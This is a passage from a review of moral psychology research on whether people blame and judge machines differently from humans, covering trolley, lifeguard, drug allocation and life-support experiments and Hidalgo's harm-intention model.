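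For the human, the researchers added a pilot who checks with his commanders and receives full authority to decide. If the duty to follow an approved decision explains the pilot's extra blame for cancelling, this authority should remove it. Participants blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, and the authorised pilot only 8.5 points more. The reduction is fairly large and in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = .07).

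Ratings of the authorised pilot also no longer differed from ratings of the AI. However, the AI ratings came from the second study, so this comparison is between participants in different experiments. Also, only the human was given new authority. Permission to decide might reduce the blame for cancelling for any agent that receives it, human or machine. Researchers would have to give a machine the same permission to show that the effect is special to humans.

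The evidence for the chain-of-command explanation is tentative, but it is more direct than the evidence for sympathy because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed what happened. The explanation doesn't apply to the mine scenario, though, because nobody gives the repairman an order.

Both explanations rest on the idea that people accept justifications from a human that they don't accept from a machine. In the mine case the justification is the difficulty of killing someone, and in the drone strike it is the commanders' approval. This could explain why blame differs while norms do not. So far, though, researchers have identified the justification only after seeing who received more blame. The idea would be more convincing if they used it to predict whether the human or the machine would receive more blame in a new dilemma.

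### Blame outside sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma every option breaks some norm, so people have to judge how good the agent's reasons were. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases where an agent either followed a norm or broke one. Across three studies, 628 participants read about harms in automated driving, medicine and military decisions to which humans and machines had both contributed while acting independently.

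In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more they blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. Meier and colleagues conclude that blame depended on whether an agent broke a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine, and that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

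This supports the view that the norms are the same, but it seems to conflict with the finding that blame differs. The two can be reconciled if unequal blame comes from unequal excuses, because an agent that has plainly broken a norm has less of an excuse. Alternatively, the studies may have been too small to find a difference. They averaged about 210 participants each, which is too few to reliably detect an interaction as small as the average in the mine experiments if each person judged only one kind of case.

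The trade-off in the third study is also relevant to experiments with a single agent. A robot always has designers, and some participants shift the blame to them, while the repairman in the mine story has nobody who could take the blame for him. But shifting blame to the designers would lower the robot's blame, so it can't explain why people blame a robot more for letting the miners die.

In other studies, people have blamed machines sometimes less and sometimes more than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which participants held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which participants judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it.

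*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports an experiment in which the agent was a robot, a human or a group of humans, and either knew or did not know that it was causing harm. Judgments of wrongness did not differ detectably among the three kinds of agent (p = .76). But when harm occurred, participants blamed the robot less than the humans, whether or not it had known. As in the mine, people judged a human and a machine alike on one moral question and differently on blame, but this time they blamed the machine less. The agent's knowledge had the largest effect in the experiment, and it affected judgments of wrongness about equally for all three kinds of agent.

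## The view that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This is a more general version of the idea that people excuse a human more readily than a machine. If it is right, the public may already think about machines much as a consequentialist does, and consequentialists would lose little by deferring to public opinion on them.

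### Matched stories about humans and machines

Most of the evidence comes from outside sacrificial dilemmas. Hidalgo and colleagues wrote dozens of short stories in which either a human or a machine does something, and ran more than 80 randomised comparisons with 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant judged seven or eight stories, either all about humans or all about machines. For most stories, participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

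In one story, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and more wrong, although the injury was the same. They also tended to see it as slightly more intentional, as if the accident were bad luck for the driver but an error by the machine. Yet participants were not simply prejudiced against machines. They were harsher on the human in stories about discrimination in hiring or university admissions, and they judged a cleaner who wiped a bathroom floor with an old national flag more harshly than a robot that did the same.

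In another story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, participants thought much better of the politician than of the algorithm. They also preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded. When the decision-maker took the safe option, they judged the two about equally.

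### The model

To summarise these patterns, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 27,000 individual responses:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + η + ε

W, H and I are how wrong, harmful and intentional a participant thought the action was, each on a scale from 0 to 1. B₁ is the effect of harm on W when there is no intention, and B₂ is the effect of intention when there is no harm. The product HI is large only when harm and intention are both high, so B₃ measures how much worse people think a harm is when the agent meant it. η allows for some participants judging more harshly than others, and ε is the remaining error.

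The researchers fitted the formula separately for machines and humans. The table gives each estimate as a range because they fitted the formula both with and without η.

| Coefficient | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (B₁) | 0.345 to 0.368 | 0.182 to 0.208 |
| Intention (B₂) | −0.168 to −0.156 | −0.163 to −0.142 |
| Harm × intention (B₃) | 0.303 to 0.354 | 0.513 to 0.540 |

Unintended harm adds almost twice as much wrongness for a machine as for a human. Whether the harm was intended affects judgments of humans much more than judgments of machines. Some values for intention are negative because the wrongness scale in this study ran from "extremely right" to "extremely wrong", and doing something harmless or helpful on purpose, such as correcting a biased admissions decision, makes it more right.

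The claim that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions exaggerates a difference of degree. In these results, harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in judged wrongness for both machines and humans, so people judge humans largely by outcomes too. Adding intention and the product of harm and intention raises the share explained to 43% for machines and 48% for humans.

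Hidalgo and colleagues also admit that their formula makes a "heroic assumption" by treating harm and intention as inputs to the judgment. Participants' ratings of both depended on whether the agent was a human or a machine. Someone angry at a driverless car may rate the injury as more harmful because of that anger, in which case the harm rating partly reflects the condemnation.

Another problem is that many of the low-intention stories were about accidents, while many of the high-intention ones were about discrimination. People may judge a biased manager more harshly than a biased algorithm because they think of prejudice as a human vice. If so, the effect of intention in the formula would really be an effect of the kind of wrongdoing.

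### The same injury, by accident and on purpose

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the same formula to new answers from 625 people in the United Kingdom. Leaving out individual differences, they estimated:

H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Suppose a pedestrian suffers an injury that people rate at 0.8 for harm. If the injury was a pure accident, I is 0 and the last two terms are zero. The predicted wrongness is then 0.161 + 0.204 × 0.8 = 0.32 for a human and 0.199 + 0.334 × 0.8 = 0.47 for a machine. If the agent injured the pedestrian entirely on purpose, I is 1 and all the terms apply.

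| Agent | Accident | On purpose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Machine | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

People should therefore judge the machine more harshly for the accident and the human slightly more harshly for the deliberate injury. But in these estimates intention also makes a considerable difference for the machine, which contradicts Hidalgo's claim in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. The US estimates are closer to his claim, since they imply that intention adds only about 0.1 to the wrongness of the same injury for a machine and a little over 0.25 for a human, although the two studies' wrongness scales are not strictly comparable.

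The predictions for the deliberate injury are also less secure than those for the accident. Half of the intention ratings in the UK study were 0.2 or lower, and none of its nine stories described someone injuring a person on purpose.

### Planning and feeling

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo wanted to know why people judge machines differently from humans. They drew on earlier research on how people perceive minds, which distinguishes agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt. People see humans as high in both, and machines as moderate in agency and low in experience. If these perceptions explain the difference, people should judge a machine more like a human when it is described as having more of these abilities.

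The researchers recruited 719 people and removed those who failed an attention check or gave the same rating throughout. Each participant read about Alice, a character who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants rated Alice's mental abilities, including whether she could tell right from wrong and feel fear. They then judged her actions in nine stories, most of them from the 2021 book.

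Agency made a difference. For the pedestrian's injury, the fitted formulas imply these judgments:

| Agent | Accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with low agency | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Human | 0.32 | 0.88 |

The average gap between the human and machine formulas, over all combinations of harm and intention, was 0.068 for low-agency machines and 0.030 for high-agency ones. If this holds outside the experiment, people will judge AI systems more as they judge humans when they come to see those systems as planning and acting for themselves.

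Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo found no consistent effect of experience, which counts somewhat against the idea that people excuse humans because humans have feelings. But the evidence that experience doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence that agency does. The researchers dropped the coefficients for experience because none was statistically significant in both versions of their analysis, and dropping them treats an uncertain effect as if it were zero. They report no direct test of whether agency matters more than experience.

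The formula also fits machines poorly. Without η, it explains 51% of the variation in judgments of the human Alice but only 27% for the machines. If outcomes dominated people's judgments of machines, harm ratings should have predicted those judgments better.

### What people think a machine knows

The formula relies on participants' own ratings of harm and intention. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer instead varied what the agent knew and what happened. Their 513 US participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that "can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many people fall seriously ill if the season is dry, but nobody is harmed if rain dilutes the fertiliser.

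Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the water as to say this of the employee or the company. They might have meant this loosely, as when people say a thermostat knows the temperature, so Stuart and Kneer offered them other wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants did not favour these weaker wordings for the robot. On average, they tended to disagree that the agents wanted to pollute the water, to about the same degree for each agent.

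The robot's knowledge also affected judgments of wrongness about as much as the human's did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people judge machines mainly by outcomes.

More surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and suspect that people look for a human to hold responsible once someone has been hurt. The effect needs replication, because it comes from one story and was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = .047) and not significant when it did not (p = .078). *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites several other studies in which people blamed AI systems more than humans for moral harm.

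Part of the conflict with Hidalgo's work may come from the choice of robot. A robot that makes its own decisions has high agency, and Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo found that people judge such machines much as they judge humans. Part may also come from the difference between knowing about a danger and intending the harm.

People may also expect more foresight from a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged an AI system and its human user, who had both contributed to an outcome. On average, they rated the AI's ability to foresee that outcome at 67.9 and the user's at 38.1. If people expect a driverless car to foresee more than a human driver could, they will see its accident as closer to negligence. They are then judging the car by what it should have known, but Hidalgo's formula has no term for foresight, so their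 judgment could appear in it as extra weight on harm.

### Blaming a machine for harm and wanting it to minimise harm

Hidalgo and colleagues believe that their principle helps to explain why people prefer utilitarian machines. In his Scientific American article, Hidalgo calls the way people judge machines consequentialist. But blaming a machine for a bad outcome is different from wanting it to choose the best outcome.

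A woman whose hospital uses a surgical robot might judge it by its outcomes, blaming it if it cuts an artery and the patient dies, however carefully it was working and however unlucky the accident. She might also think that the robot must never kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. These views are consistent because the first is about how to judge the robot after something has gone wrong, and the second is about what it may choose to do.

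Her two views may both come from caring so much about the harm a machine does to people that she will not let it harm anyone for the sake of others. The H in Hidalgo's formula is the perceived harm of a single action, and the formula has no term for what would have happened otherwise, which a consequentialist has to consider. Someone asked how harmful it was to divert a train into a miner may answer "extremely" because the miner died, without subtracting the four lives saved. Giving harm more weight would then make this person more opposed to the sacrifice.

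The opposite combination is also possible. Someone might want driverless cars to minimise expected deaths and therefore refuse to blame a car that made the best choice but had a bad outcome by chance.

Outcome-based blame can also discourage a developer from building a consequentialist machine. Suppose that in the tsunami story the attempt to save everyone had a 60% chance of success instead of 50%. It would save 6,000 people on average, compared with 5,000 for the safe option, so a consequentialist who counts expected lives would choose it. But there would be a 40% chance that everyone in the town would die, and the public would then condemn the algorithm. A developer who wanted to avoid this would have a reason to program the safe option instead.

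Hidalgo and colleagues have some evidence of their own on whether people want machines to choose the best outcome, from repeating the 2015 mine experiment with 711 people. Each participant judged both the repairman and the robot. About half read the original story. Averaged over the two agents, they gave 45 points of blame for diverting the train and 37 for leaving it alone, and this gap did not differ detectably between the man and the robot. The rest read that the single miner was the repairman's father or the robot's builder. They gave the robot 38 points for diverting the train and 32 for leaving it alone.

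Participants who wanted the robot to minimise deaths should have blamed it more for doing nothing than for acting. In the original story, 27% called the robot's inaction wrong and 21% called its action wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. So even Hidalgo's own data show little sign that people who give more weight to the harm a machine causes also want it to kill one person to save four.

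## The view that machines must follow stricter rules than people

Some experiments suggest that people give machines less freedom than humans to break a moral rule to bring about better consequences. If so, developers who infer what the public wants from machines from what it expects of humans will make machines more consequentialist than the public wants. Consequentialists who accept the case for deferring to the public would then have to give up more than studies of human decisions suggest. The evidence comes from stories about rescues at sea, scarce resources and the ending of life support.

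### Saving the innocent or saving more people

In the mine dilemma, a robot obeys the rule against killing by doing nothing, so people who blame it for letting four miners die may simply object to a machine doing nothing. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed this ambiguity with a dilemma in which the agent has to act whichever option it chooses. They ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey of about 19,000 people.

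Their story is set in the future. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water and drift apart. A lifeguard, either a human or a robot, has time to save the fisherman or the two boaters, but not both. Saving the boaters saves more lives, but it leaves an innocent man to die while the people who caused the accident live.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults learned whom the lifeguard had saved and rated their approval from 1 to 7. They rated the robot 1.01 points higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the boaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.31 points and could easily be due to chance. The gap between these two differences was only just statistically significant (p = .04). These participants seemed to accept either choice from a human but to want the robot to save the innocent man, even if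 that meant one more death.

Two laboratory experiments, with 186 and 266 people, tested whether the effect depended on the kind of robot. In one, participants read about an android that could think for itself or a drone that only followed its program. They approved less of the android than of the other agents when it saved the boaters, but this was not true of the drone. In the other experiment, the drone could think for itself and the android could not. Participants now preferred that the robot save the fisherman, whether it was the android or the drone. Either a humanlike body or a humanlike mind seems enough to produce the effect, although the samples were too small to be conclusive.

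The researchers also tested a version with only one boater, so that the same number of people would die either way. The 446 participants strongly preferred saving the fisherman, and their preference did not differ detectably between the human lifeguard and the robots. People evidently want human lifeguards to consider innocence too.

In the web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio, the researchers asked only about a robot. About 89% of respondents put saving the fisherman on the acceptable side of the scale, and 67% put saving the two drunk boaters on the unacceptable side. When the researchers described the crash as a pure accident, respondents rated the two rescues almost equally, at 5.1 for saving two people and 4.9 for saving one.

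The survey had no human lifeguard for comparison, so it can't show that people are stricter with machines. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the Finnish public. Still, most respondents rejected the choice that saves more lives.

### The reversal when everyone is equally innocent or guilty

Sundvall and colleagues followed the survey with three larger, preregistered experiments. Each participant read about either a human lifeguard or a humanlike android, and rated how acceptable it would be to save the fisherman and how acceptable to save the boaters. In the first two experiments, with 912 English speakers and 811 people in the Czech Republic, either the boaters or the fisherman had been drunk. In the third, with 915 English speakers, both parties were equally innocent or equally guilty.

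The table gives the android's average rating minus the human's on a 7-point scale, so a negative number means people found the choice less acceptable when the android made it.

| Who caused the accident | Whom the lifeguard saved | English speakers | Czechs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two boaters | The two boaters | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| The fisherman | The fisherman | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Both parties or neither | The fisherman | −0.49 | not tested |
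| Both parties or neither | The two boaters | −0.05 | not tested |

The first row repeats the original conflict between saving the innocent and saving more people. The Czech participants judged the android more harshly for saving the two guilty boaters, but the English speakers did not. The effect that gave the paper its title is therefore less certain than it seemed after the first experiment.

The second row shows a larger and more consistent difference. An android that saves a drunk fisherman leaves two innocent people to drown. This is wrong if the innocent should be saved first, and also if, as a consequentialist would argue, the android should save the most lives.

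When everyone was equally innocent or guilty, the result of the first experiment reversed. Participants judged the android more harshly than the human for saving one person and about the same for saving two, so they held the machine more strictly to the consequentialist choice.

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people expect humans and robots to follow the same norms, but judge robots more harshly for breaking the norm that stands out most in the situation. Across their pooled experiments, people rated robots 0.29 standard deviations lower than humans for saving the guilty, and only 0.06 lower for saving the innocent. People therefore hold machines more strictly to the same rule, whether that rule is to save the innocent or to save as many people as possible.

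Some evidence suggests that innocence matters more to people when the rescuer is a robot. In one pooled analysis, the effect of innocence on approval was 1.46 standard deviations for robots and 1.15 for humans, while the effect of the number of people saved did not differ reliably between the two. But the difference in the effect of innocence was no longer statistically significant in a model that allowed for more variation between studies.

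The scale may also exaggerate the contrast between good and bad choices. In the web survey, 72.5% of respondents gave the robot the highest possible rating for saving the innocent fisherman. If most people also give a human the highest rating, the two ratings can hardly differ, even if people are generally stricter with machines. This is less of a problem when everyone is equally innocent, because the survey ratings for saving two people were then well below the top of the scale.

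Besides the idea that a robot never panics, Sundvall and colleagues suggest that people may want a machine to prove it deserves the job. A human lifeguard also risks drowning, which may earn some goodwill. None of the experiments tested these explanations against each other.

### Fairness and value forks

In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) go further than Sundvall and colleagues. They report that, when resources were scarce, more people wanted an AI to choose fairness over greater total welfare than wanted a human to do so. They call this a value fork, a case in which people want an AI to choose differently from a human in the same position.

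If people think a machine and a human should choose differently in the same situation, that challenges the view that the same norms apply to both more directly than unequal blame does, since unequal blame can reflect how far people excuse each agent.

Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and two patients who need it. Anna would gain ten years of life from it and Ben would gain six. Giving the drug to Anna produces ten extra years of life. Tossing a coin gives both patients the same chance, but produces only (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 years on average.

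Someone who thinks that a doctor should give the drug to Anna, but that an AI should toss a coin, wants the AI to give up an average of two years of life per decision for the sake of fairness. Over a thousand such decisions, the AI would save about 2,000 fewer years of life than doctors would. A consequentialist who counts only years of life would see this as a loss caused by deferring to the public. Developers who had asked the public only about doctors would not know that people wanted the AI to accept this loss.

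However, a value fork can exist even when most people don't want the AI to choose fairness. Suppose 30% of people want the doctor to toss the coin and 45% want the AI to do so. There is a fork, but most people still want the AI to give the drug to Anna.

People could have a moral reason for holding machines and humans to different norms. A doctor who favours the patients with the most to gain affects only her own patients, but if hundreds of hospitals used the same AI system, patients with less to gain would lose out at all of them. Someone who objects to this would do so even if the system's predictions were perfect.

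### Decisions to end life support

Studies of medical decisions provide the largest body of evidence that people object more when a machine ends a life than when a human does. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The researchers call all eight exploratory because none of their preregistered hypotheses held up consistently.

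In the basic story, set in 2051, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and then either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated their moral approval on a scale from 1 to 7.

Among 628 English speakers, approval for turning off the life support was 0.76 points higher when the doctor was human than when it was a robot. There was no detectable difference in approval when the doctor kept the life support on. A Czech version with 301 participants found the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points for turning it off.

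In Sundvall's experiments, people were harsher on the robot when it made the choice they liked less. In this study, participants generally approved more of turning off Andy's life support than of keeping it on, yet they were harsher on the robot for turning it off. A stricter rule against letting machines end a life could explain this, while a general wish for machines to do the right thing can't easily do so.

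Andy's case differs from a sacrificial dilemma because the story does not mention anyone who would live if he died. A person who doesn't want a robot to turn off Andy's ventilator might still want it to divert a train away from four miners. The results are evidence of greater caution about ending a life, but they don't show how many other lives would have to be at stake to outweigh that caution.

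#### The amount of automation

Laakasuo and colleagues next divided the roles between two agents, one that recommended turning off the life support and one that made the decision. In a Finnish experiment with 285 people and an English-language one with 401, approval was highest when both agents were human, lower when an AI advised a human doctor, and lowest when an AI advised a robot. Approval of the all-human team was 0.57 points above the average for the other two teams in the Finnish experiment and 0.77 points above it in the English-language one.

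Approval was therefore lower than for an all-human team even when a human made the final decision. A larger experiment, with 1,154 people, added a robot that made the decision after a human's recommendation. Approval of turning off the life support again fell as machines took over more of the process, but approval of keeping it on stayed the same.

#### The patient's wishes

Andy can't say what he wants, but in another experiment, 830 people read about a conscious, terminally ill patient who could not breathe properly and repeatedly asked to die. The doctor did one of four things: never started a respirator, removed one, gave a dangerous treatment for the pain, or deliberately ended the patient's life with deep sedation.

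Participants approved more of the human doctor than of the robot, by 0.43 points on average. Removing the respirator, the closest match to Andy's case, was the only response without a statistically significant difference. Laakasuo and colleagues take this as a sign that people object less to the machine when the patient has asked to die. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that the asymmetry disappeared for active euthanasia, including a lethal injection, but the experiment still found a difference for deliberate lethal sedation.

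The evidence that the patient's wishes play a role is also weak. The human doctor still scored 0.29 points higher for removing the respirator, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. In the overall test, the gap did not vary reliably among the four responses. Apart from the request, the story also differed from Andy's in that this patient was suffering and close to death.

The ratings of the deliberate killing are weak evidence that people hold robots more firmly than humans to the rule against killing. Participants rated the robot 0.35 points lower for that killing than for the other responses, and the human 0.23 points lower. Only the robot's difference was statistically significant, but the two differences are similar in size.

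In an earlier study, as Laakasuo and colleagues summarise it, people approved equally of a human nurse who forced medication on an unwilling patient and one who respected the refusal. They tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. This looks much more like a deontological norm, because the patient's right to refuse limits what the robot may do for the patient's own good.

### Distrust of machines or different norms

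An obvious objection to all this evidence is that people may apply the same rule to a doctor and an AI but reach different verdicts because they expect the AI to make more mistakes. Whether people distrust machines or hold them to a different norm matters for the case for deference, because distrust should fade if people come to see that machines are reliable, while a different norm could remain.

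The drug allocation shows how distrust could produce a value fork. If the decision-maker correctly identifies the patient with more to gain with probability q, treating the patient identified as having more to gain produces an average of 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q years of life, compared with 8 for the coin toss.

Suppose a participant thinks a doctor would be right 95% of the time and an AI 60% of the time. She would expect the doctor's choice to produce 9.8 years of life and the AI's 8.4, compared with 8 for a coin toss. She might think fairness is worth giving up for an extra 1.8 years but not for 0.4. She would then want the doctor to choose Anna and the AI to toss a coin, although she values fairness and years of life the same way in both cases.

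Distrust could also explain Andy's case. If a doctor wrongly keeps him on life support, someone can correct the mistake later, but nobody can undo his death. Suppose someone thinks it is acceptable to turn off life support only when the chance of recovery is below 5%. She might put Andy's chance at 2% if a doctor tells her he will most likely never wake up, but at 10% if an AI tells her the same thing. She would then approve of the doctor's decision to turn off life support and reject the AI's, even though she applies the same rule to both.

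The asymmetry is poor evidence of different norms, because distrust of a machine's predictions could also produce it. Such distrust would mainly lower approval of the choice that is worse if the prediction is wrong. A general reluctance to let machines decide would lower approval of both choices, so the asymmetry counts against that explanation. Laakasuo and colleagues themselves suggest that people may want an uncertain decision-maker to choose the safer option.

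#### Dilemmas that need no prediction

One way to separate the two explanations is to use a dilemma in which there is little the machine could get wrong. The boat story comes close, because it specifies who was drunk and how many people are in the water, and the lifeguard rescues the people it chooses. Doubts about a robot's medical predictions can't explain why people judge it more harshly for saving one person when it could have saved two.

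The boat experiments are therefore better evidence about moral standards than the first end-of-life experiments, but they don't rule out every kind of distrust. Sundvall and colleagues did not measure how competent participants thought the lifeguards were, and someone might see an unwelcome choice as a malfunction in a robot but as a considered decision in a human.

#### Describing both agents as equally competent

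Another approach is to tell participants how competent each agent is. Laakasuo and colleagues had 1,089 people read about a human or robot doctor. The doctor either worked very precisely and earned colleagues' praise or made constant mistakes. Each participant judged both turning off the life support and keeping it on.

If distrust were the whole explanation, people should have judged a competent robot and a competent human alike. They nearly did when judging the decision to turn off life support, with a difference of 0.15 points (p = .19). But a new difference appeared for the decision to keep it on, with the competent human scoring 0.47 points higher than the competent robot.

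The first result weakens the evidence that people have a stricter rule against machines ending a life. Once participants read that the robot was good at its job, they no longer objected to it much more than to the human. The second result suggests that distrust is not the only factor. Participants approved less of the competent robot when it kept Andy alive than when it turned off the life support, so they were harsher on a machine that made the less popular choice, as in the boat experiments.

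A weakness of this test is that participants may believe different things about the human and the robot even when the descriptions are identical. For example, they may take "competent" to mean competent for a robot. To account for this, researchers would need to ask participants how likely each agent was to be wrong, then compare people who gave the same answer for the human and the robot.

#### Stating the accuracy

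In the last end-of-life experiment, 1,097 people read about an AI that turned off a patient's life support. The researchers gave the AI's past accuracy as a number, which leaves less room for interpretation, and varied it from 77% to 97%. They also varied whether the AI used a method that was easy to explain, such as a decision tree, or one that was not, such as a deep neural network.

Participants approved slightly more when the AI could explain its method (0.21 points) and when it was more accurate (about 0.02 points for each extra percentage point). The researchers estimated that an AI that could not explain itself would need to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to get the same approval as one that could. Raising the accuracy from 77% to 97% added about 0.4 points, roughly half the gap between human and robot in the first experiment.

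This comparison between experiments is rough, and the last experiment had no human doctor. That experiment shows that people care about accuracy and explanations when they judge a machine, but they may care just as much when they judge a human. A much better test would give a human doctor the same range of accuracy figures. If people still approved of one more than the other when both were right 97% of the time, distrust of the machine's accuracy probably wouldn't explain the difference.

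#### A competent robot that overrides a refusal

The study of nurses is currently the best evidence of a stricter norm that distrust can't easily explain. Laakasuo and colleagues also varied the nurses' competence, and they report that the difference between judgments of the human and the robot remained when the nurses were highly competent and weakened when they were incompetent. Competence affected people's judgments of the human nurse's decisions, but not of the robot's.

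A record of excellent work did not make people more willing to let the robot force medication on a patient, which suggests that their objection was not that it would make mistakes. They seem to have thought that skill can give a human nurse, but not a robot, some authority to override a patient's refusal.

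## How the answer changes with the dilemma

The evidence for each of these views comes mostly from one kind of dilemma. Malle and colleagues' 2015 study used a dilemma set in a mine, Sundvall and colleagues used a boating accident, and Laakasuo and colleagues used a hospital. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the dilemmas rather than from how people judge machines. Experiments that compared humans and machines in more than one dilemma, or that varied how the victim dies, are the best test of this.

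### The switch and the footbridge

In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, people set similar norms for a human and a robot in the switch case, but in the footbridge case fewer wanted the human to push than wanted the robot to. This value fork runs in the opposite direction from the one Kneer and Viehoff report for scarce resources. A developer who applied the human norm to robots would build a robot that is less likely to push than the public wants, although most people might still oppose pushing by either.

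In their second study, Chu and Liu asked people to judge decisions that the agent had already made. People judged the decision they required more to be the more moral one, for both agents and in both dilemmas. Chu and Liu contrast this with earlier research in which people set similar norms for humans and machines but judged the same decisions differently depending on who made them.

The two findings may be compatible, because Chu and Liu's participants judged how moral a decision was, while many of the earlier results concern blame, which also depends on how much people excuse the agent.

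Zhang and colleagues also compared the two dilemmas, but their results went in the opposite direction. In their third experiment, 236 students read both stories, with the same kind of agent making the same kind of choice in each. In the switch case, the students rated the AI program's choice as less permissible than the railway worker's (50.0 points out of 100, compared with 58.6). In the footbridge case, their ratings of the two agents' choices did not detectably differ.

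The 8.6-point gap averages over agents that diverted the trolley and agents that did not, and most of it comes from the second group. The students rated diverting the trolley at 51.2 for the AI and 54.5 for the human, a small difference. They rated leaving it on course at 48.9 for the AI and 62.8 for the human. If anything, the students objected to an AI letting five people die, not to an AI diverting the trolley.

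The blame ratings show the same pattern only in the third experiment. The table gives average blame in the switch case, on a scale from 0 to 100, for that experiment and for the first, in which the students read no other dilemma.

| Experiment and agent | Diverted the trolley | Did not divert it |
|---|---|---|
| First, human | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| First, AI program | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Third, human | 47.7 | 34.0 |
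| Third, AI program | 44.4 | 44.4 |

In both experiments, the AI received about 10 points more blame than the human for doing nothing. This is close to the 8 or 9 extra points that Komatsu and colleagues found for robots in the mine. The difference in blame for acting varied far more, with the AI receiving 14.9 points more than the human in the first experiment and 3.3 points less in the third.

The dilemma can't explain this change, because the switch story was the same both times. The change may be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 or 60 students. In the third experiment, the gap between acting and not acting was 13.6 points for the human and zero for the AI, but even this difference falls just short of statistical significance, according to a rough calculation from the standard errors.

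Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason. Half of the students in the third experiment read about the footbridge first. The push may have provoked such a strong reaction that, when they then read about the switch, they kept thinking about what the agent did and thought less about whether it was a human or an AI. If so, people's judgments of an AI at a switch depend partly on what they have just read.

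Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between the two dilemmas in a similar way. They draw on dual-process theory, which holds that moral judgments come from both quick emotional reactions and slower reasoning. In their account, the switch case provokes little emotion, so people have attention left to notice that a machine is deciding and to object to that. In the footbridge case, horror at the push dominates people's judgment, whether a human or a machine does the pushing. The researchers did not measure emotion or reasoning, and they call their interpretations speculation.

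Their explanation also doesn't fit Chu and Liu's results, in which the agent mattered on the footbridge but not at the switch. In their first study, Chu and Liu asked what the agent should do, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings of a choice already made. Chu and Liu also asked about a robot, which people can easily picture pushing someone. Zhang and colleagues asked about an "artificial intelligence program" and did not explain how a program could push a man off a bridge.

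### Killing someone as a means, without a push

In the footbridge case, the agent pushes the victim and uses his death as a means of saving the others. Either feature could explain why people in Chu and Liu's study treated humans and robots differently. Two other experiments help separate these features, because in both the agent uses the victim's body to stop a vehicle but doesn't touch him.

In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, Hristova and Grinberg (2016) extended their 2015 study of the metal plant by adding answers about agents that did nothing, for a combined total of 328 participants. The agent can stop a runaway trolley by pressing a button. In one version, the button drops a heavy container onto the rails, and a worker standing on it dies in the fall. In the other, the button releases the safety belt of a worker hanging above the rails,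 and his body and tools stop the trolley.

Before they learned the agent's choice, participants said whether it should press the button. The table gives the share who said yes.

| Agent | Death is a side effect | Worker's body stops the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 79% | 60% |
| Humanoid robot | 85% | 60% |
| Automated system | 85% | 65% |

Using the worker's body reduced support for the sacrifice by about 20 percentage points for every agent. Hristova and Grinberg had expected a larger difference between human and machine when the death was a means, but the figures don't show one. Each percentage comes from only about 55 people, so the comparison could have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points.

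Participants did distinguish between the agents when they rated the choice afterwards. On a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 7 ("completely right"), they gave the humanoid robot 4.6 for pressing the button and 3.4 for not pressing it. The automated system received 4.9 and 3.3. For the man, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, at 4.2 for pressing and 3.7 for not pressing. (The 2016 paper prints the man's two averages the other way round, but its overall averages and the 2015 paper both indicate that 4.2 belongs to pressing the button.)

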